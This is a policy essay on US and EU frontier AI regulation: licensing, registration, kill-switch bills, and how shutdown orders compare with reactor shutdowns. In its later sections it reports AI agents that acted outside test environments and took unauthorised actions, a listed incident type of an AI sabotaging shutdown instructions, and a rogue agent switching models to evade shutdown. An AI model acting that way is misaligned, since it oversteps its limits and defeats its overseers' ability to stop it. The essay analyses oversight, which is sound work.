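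- A developer that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess its safeguards at least every six months.

A large developer couldn't develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. Registration resembles a licence in that respect, but the company would only have to state its owners, addresses and contacts and pay a fee, and the penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day.

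The FRONTIER Act would license verification organisations rather than AI developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that only the very large developers would have a licensed organisation judge whether their safety practices are adequate. The other developers would be audited yearly on whether they follow the framework they chose.

Even for the largest developers, a bad assessment wouldn't by itself stop a model. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would fix the problem, and the assessor would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The assessor would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a loose standard that a very useful model could meet despite a substantial risk of disaster. If the assessor found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer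 the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only if there were new findings. A court challenge wouldn't suspend the order. Each violation could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

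This is a well-designed shutdown power. The Secretary could restrict particular users or uses, which officials couldn't easily do when they took Fable 5 offline in June. The order would also cover any later model trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. Officials who feared an imminent catastrophe could act only through this procedure. They couldn't send another export letter for that reason, though they might try to cite a different reason.

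But an emergency power, unlike a licence, puts the burden of proof on the government once the first order has expired. A nuclear plant that stops on the regulator's orders usually stays off until its owner shows that it is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could start again when the order lapsed unless the Secretary showed that the danger remained.

### The other bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain shutdown controls and would provide for shutdown orders. It would apply to a company that earns at least $500 million a year from an AI system and spent more than $100 million developing it, measured by what the computing would cost at cloud prices. The company would have to keep the ability to cut off users, disable particular functions, reduce the system's computing power and shut it down completely.

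The Homeland Security Secretary could order these steps after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Anadolu Agency reports that the order would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by limiting access. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, though this wouldn't suspend the order, and could later go to a federal appeals court. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day, compared with a maximum of $10,000 a day under the American wiretap law.

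The bill's main weakness is that it applies only after something has gone wrong. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and incidents during structured testing wouldn't count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted calls for the bill, began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill might therefore not have covered it.

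In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is narrower than their 2023 framework. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part. A developer would have to submit its model for testing but wouldn't have to pass, so this isn't a licence either. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could lead to a licence.

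Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would pause the development of advanced models until a federal agency existed to protect the public from them. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply above 10²⁵ operations, and that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would review models. If developers needed a favourable review to proceed, the review would amount to a licence. The bill's ban on superintelligence would not be a licence, because no applicant could get permission. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, which some current models arguably already have. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

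Other members of Congress have narrower plans. Senator Mark Warner wants the government's standards institute to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

### State and European law

California's frontier AI law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's similar law, which also includes registration, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed one too. None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval. A frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

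As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three states' laws as targets. A state licence that depended on an outside safety assessment would probably also be void, because the ban covers any requirement to get certification or approval before developing or releasing a model. Congress could therefore block state licensing without creating a federal licence.

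The EU's rules are stronger. Under its AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test the model and require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

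A provider can still put a new model on the market without the Commission's consent, so the Act works more like a general rule with strong inspection and recall powers.

| Law or bill | Does the developer need permission first? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No, but large developers must register | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Homeland Security Secretary, after a listed incident |
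| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | It must take part in testing but needn't pass | The bill forbids deployment by developers that don't take part |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Probably, once the pause ends | The bill itself pauses advanced development |
| State frontier laws | No | Mainly fines, not stop orders |
| EU AI Act | No, but it must notify the Commission | European Commission, within the EU market |

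### After the November elections

According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January, when any bill that hasn't passed will lapse.

The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Sanders–Casar bill were all still in committee in late November. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, Lieu will help to set the agenda, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

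Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, according to a summary she released on 19 November, which is reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

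That could lose the bill Republican votes it needs. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A narrow bill with Republican sponsors, like the AI Kill Switch Act, has a better chance than a full licensing system, which no prominent Republican in Congress seems to be promoting.

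### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

Critics of Altman's 2023 proposal suspected that OpenAI wanted rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford. Their suspicion was reasonable, because a safety case costs roughly the same for a company with one model as for one with ten. An established developer would also know the regulator's staff, and could use the licensing process to complain about its competitors, as SpaceX did about EchoStar.

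A high spending threshold would address much of this concern. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford a compliance department, while university researchers and most start-ups would need no licence. A regulator could also license every developer that qualified, because AI licences needn't be limited in number as spectrum licences are. The burden would fall mainly on a company just crossing the threshold, so the regulator should give it time and help to comply.

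### What happens as the thresholds age?

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are badly designed because officials could raise them but never lower them. Raising them makes sense if cheaper computing brings in companies whose models are harmless, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model that took less computing to train. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The EU has the best approach so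 far, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. An American licensing system could do the same, with a published reason and a right of appeal.

### Are there enough experts?

A regulator would have to compete for evaluators with the companies it regulates, which can pay them far more. The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write three sets of rules within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also lists reviewing incident reports, licensing the verification organisations and advising on emergency orders among the duties of the Under Secretary's office. The bill's fees would cover only the cost of the register.

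ControlAI's proposal to fund the regulator from fees is better, because a few developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay for several hundred specialists. Private assessors can add to the government's staff, but they would recruit from the same small group of people. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, which would give them less reason to be strict. A licensing law should probably start with the few largest developers and expand only as the regulator hires more staff.

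### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what an American licence could control. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish. In the 1990s the government required an export licence to publish encryption software online. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this violated the First Amendment. The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, but that the government can have good reasons to regulate what the code does.

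Courts haven't decided how this applies to model weights. Limits on training runs should be the easiest to defend, because they regulate a large industrial facility. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend, and a licence that depended on a model's political output would probably fail. Congress could reduce the legal risk by limiting the grounds for refusal to specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving out any general public-interest test.

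In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, get a prompt court ruling and carry the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Commerce Secretary, but it generally keeps courts from reviewing a provisional order, which can last 45 days. A developer could argue that this is too long to wait for review if the order stops it from publishing. A full licence would face a more basic problem if courts treated releasing a model as speech. Its main safety advantage is that the applicant has to prove its case, but the regulator might then have to prove the danger instead.

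## Why shutdown orders may work worse for AI than for reactors

Even if a licensing law survived every court challenge, it could still fail to stop a dangerous model. A reactor shutdown order applies to a single site, but an AI developer can fully obey a shutdown order while someone else runs a copy of its model in another country.

In some ways AI is easier to stop than a reactor. A data centre has no decay heat, so nobody has to keep cooling it after the power goes off. The R Street Institute notes that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide less than seven hours after receiving the June order.

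| | Reactor | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | A chain reaction | A training run, or a service that customers use |
| Where it is | One building | A few very large data centres for training, and often many more for use |
| Whether a copy can run elsewhere | No | Yes, if someone has the weights |
| How people detect danger | Instruments, inspections and decades of operating records | Tests, logs and reports from outsiders |
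| Who depends on it | Electricity customers, whom other plants can usually supply | Businesses whose software may rely on one model |
| What restarting takes | Repairs, the regulator's consent and a slow physical start-up | A fix, any consent the law requires, and reloading the weights |

### How long it takes to copy a model

A large reactor holds around 100 tonnes of uranium. Used fuel is so radioactive that workers move it under water or in shielded casks that can weigh more than 100 tonnes. A thief could hardly take the fuel unnoticed, and would need another reactor to generate power from it.

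Model weights are much easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so at full speed it would move the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte each, copying them would take about 37 minutes.

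The thief wouldn't need a large data centre either. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them (two ordinary AI servers) could hold the one-terabyte model with some room left for its calculations. That is enough to run a copy, though not to serve millions of customers.

No order can bring back a stolen copy of a model's weights, but a licence condition could slow down the theft. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that store the weights to 10 million bits a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take just over nine days, giving security staff much longer to notice. An inspector could test the limit by trying to exceed it.

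Developers that publish their weights, as Moonshot did, deliberately give up this control. A government could still order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run the model. Most businesses would probably stop using it, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights and owned suitable chips could keep running it.

### Training needs sites that are hard to hide

Frontier training is easier to control than running a copy of a model because it needs far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends continued, the largest training run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips within two years.

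The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. In November 2026 the computers at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 could draw about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds these sites from satellite images, permits and company announcements, and sometimes estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. Its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. A government that could send inspectors should be able to get more accurate figures.

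When a reactor stops, the grid operator sees the electricity disappear. A satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what the computers are doing, and one data centre may train a model and serve customers at the same time. A regulator would therefore need inspectors or access to logs to confirm that a training run had stopped.

Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. At the chip speed assumed for the invented licence in the previous section, 10,000 chips could do 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in about 290 days. They would draw roughly 14 megawatts, and Epoch AI generally tracks only sites that will reach about 100 megawatts. A developer could therefore cross the legal threshold without appearing in a survey like Epoch AI's, although it would probably be well behind the leading companies by the time it finished.

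Some researchers want to build the permission into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that wouldn't run without a valid "operating license", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI research centre at Berkeley, told Hall about a similar idea in which each chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Such chips could stop a stolen copy of a model even in another country. But chips already in use wouldn't have this control, and a hacker who blocked the messages could shut down many data centres at once. Foreign customers might also buy Chinese chips to avoid depending on the US government's permission.

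### How much time a domestic stop buys

Foreign developers can keep working while American ones obey a shutdown order. The lag between closed models and openly released ones, many of which are Chinese, is a rough measure of how much this matters. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in ability was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

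If the lag stays at four months, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability about four months after the closed model is released. A shutdown order issued on release day would therefore restrict access to that ability for about four months. If officials took three months to discover the danger, the order would restrict access for only about one month.

The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and suggested that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show. If the same applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. The analysis also warned that testers may run open models through outside companies that degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap. On a furniture-assembly reasoning test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*,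 open models were about seven months behind.

Chinese developers also have less computing power at any one site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A domestic shutdown might slow some rivals too, because they can't train on the answers of an offline model.

Four to eight months is long enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws a new model can exploit, or for a developer to improve its safeguards. It probably isn't long enough to prepare for a model that helps people make biological weapons. A longer delay would take agreement between governments, since an American licence can't bind a Chinese company operating in China.

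### When harm comes before detection

A reactor's instruments can trigger an automatic shutdown within seconds if, for example, the coolant pressure falls. AI companies have no instrument that detects a dangerous model as reliably. In 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their test environments. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations its models had affected, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

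An emergency order would have come too late to prevent these incidents. Hold points before training and release would give a regulator an earlier chance to act, but they wouldn't help much if the regulator relied on the same tests that had missed the problem. It should therefore also check precautions that matter however the model behaves, such as whether the test environment is properly isolated and whether someone is watching the logs. Inspectors can check these much more confidently than they can predict what a new model will do.

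Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem. The acid at Davis-Besse ate through the reactor's lid for years before anyone found the cavity. But the damage was obvious once somebody looked in the right place, whereas AI researchers may disagree about whether a strange test result means a model is dangerous.

### Keeping customers running

When a reactor stops, other power stations can usually supply the missing electricity. A business that has built its software around one AI model may have more trouble replacing it, because another model can respond differently to the same instructions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act raised concerns about business continuity. Cutting the power to a whole data centre would stop everything else running there, according to *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, a USA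 Today report carried by the Arizona Daily Star.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials reduce the damage by throttling a system or disabling one of its abilities instead of shutting it down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that they could also make a developer move customers to a backup or an earlier version. An older model that is worse at hacking could handle most office work while engineers fix the new one. A licence could require developers to keep such a model ready and practise moving customers to it.

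Companies that use agents can prepare too. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has developed a product that can stop a single request, one agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs to work.

A rogue agent may also be able to change models. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that an agent consists of a model and a harness, a small program that can use one company's model and then switch to another's. He argued that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping such an agent. This seems too pessimistic when the agent depends on commercial models, because the companies can warn one another and close its accounts. The problem is more serious if the agent runs downloaded weights on computers that nobody has located.

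### What happened when developers paused training

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own training in the summer of 2026, which gives some evidence of what a stop involves.

OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better and monitor them more closely. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the large run restarted on 28 August, but that some small experimental runs were still on hold.

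OpenAI kept working on products for customers during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said the new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and "great cost", but the article does not give the total cost.

Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* adds that some of this training was still waiting for manual review by staff or for better monitoring tools.

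Pausing training is fairly simple technically. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from the last one. A pause mainly causes delay and leaves chips idle. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million, which is about a tenth of what the Davis-Besse shutdown cost the plant's owner. The developer could reduce that loss by using many of the chips for something else.

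A regulator could order similar pauses, stopping one kind of training until the developer had made specific repairs, but it would have to check that the developer had complied. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to stop and when it was safe to restart, and the public mostly has to rely on their accounts of what happened.

Regulators also can't rely on developers to pause voluntarily. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. A licence condition binding every American developer would remove much of this disadvantage, but not the part that comes from foreign competitors.

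### The argument over mandatory kill switches

Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, thinks a government kill switch is more likely to cause new problems than to stop a rogue system. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use one immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop improving, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He worries that officials could abuse their control over a technology people use for speech, and that Chinese developers would remain outside American law.

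Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off or when using it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first question. The company would carry out the Homeland Security Secretary's order, and officials wouldn't have direct access to its servers. The bill is less clear about when an order would be justified. Anadolu Agency lists "pursuing a goal its developer never intended" among the possible triggers, a phrase that could describe anything from a serious loss of control to an ordinary bug.

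The bill's sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, argue that developers currently have no legal duty to keep a working off switch. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) also objects that the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, disputes that it would hold the industry back. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, arguing that customers will trust companies with more important work if those companies can control their systems.

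Thierer is probably right that officials would be slow. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a model's operator is better placed than the government to act quickly. But he pointed out that operators have little reason to shut down their own systems if they aren't liable for the damage. A government order is therefore most useful when a company could stop its model but doesn't want to.

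The worry about Chinese developers matters less for the incidents that prompted the bill. Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that closed models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. American developers ran those models and could have turned them off. Vermeer told Hall that local measures could be enough for incidents like those seen so far, but that stopping a system worldwide would be "almost impossible".

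Reason also blames slow approvals for America's weak commercial drone industry. That is a better argument against hold points than against the AI Kill Switch Act, which wouldn't make developers wait for permission. Thierer's concern about abuse is more serious. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline without publishing its evidence, and a vaguely worded kill-switch law could let officials do that again.

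### Which stops a government can enforce

A shutdown order is easiest to enforce when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can cut off access within hours, and officials can check by trying to use the service. If other cloud companies also offer the model, the order has to cover them too. Restarting is quick, so a mistaken order does less harm than an unnecessary reactor shutdown usually does, and officials may be less afraid to issue one. But the developer can also secretly restart the model for its own staff, so the regulator needs people inside the company.

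A government can also stop frontier training within its borders, provided it has inspectors who can read the logs. It can use satellite images and power records to decide where to send the inspectors. It would have more trouble with small training runs, and this will matter more as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

A shutdown order can't reliably stop people from using copies of a model that have already left the developer's control. The most important hold point in an AI licence is the one before a developer publishes a model's weights, because no later order can reverse that decision. The weights also need protection from theft as soon as training produces a dangerous ability, which may be months before the company asks for permission to release the model.
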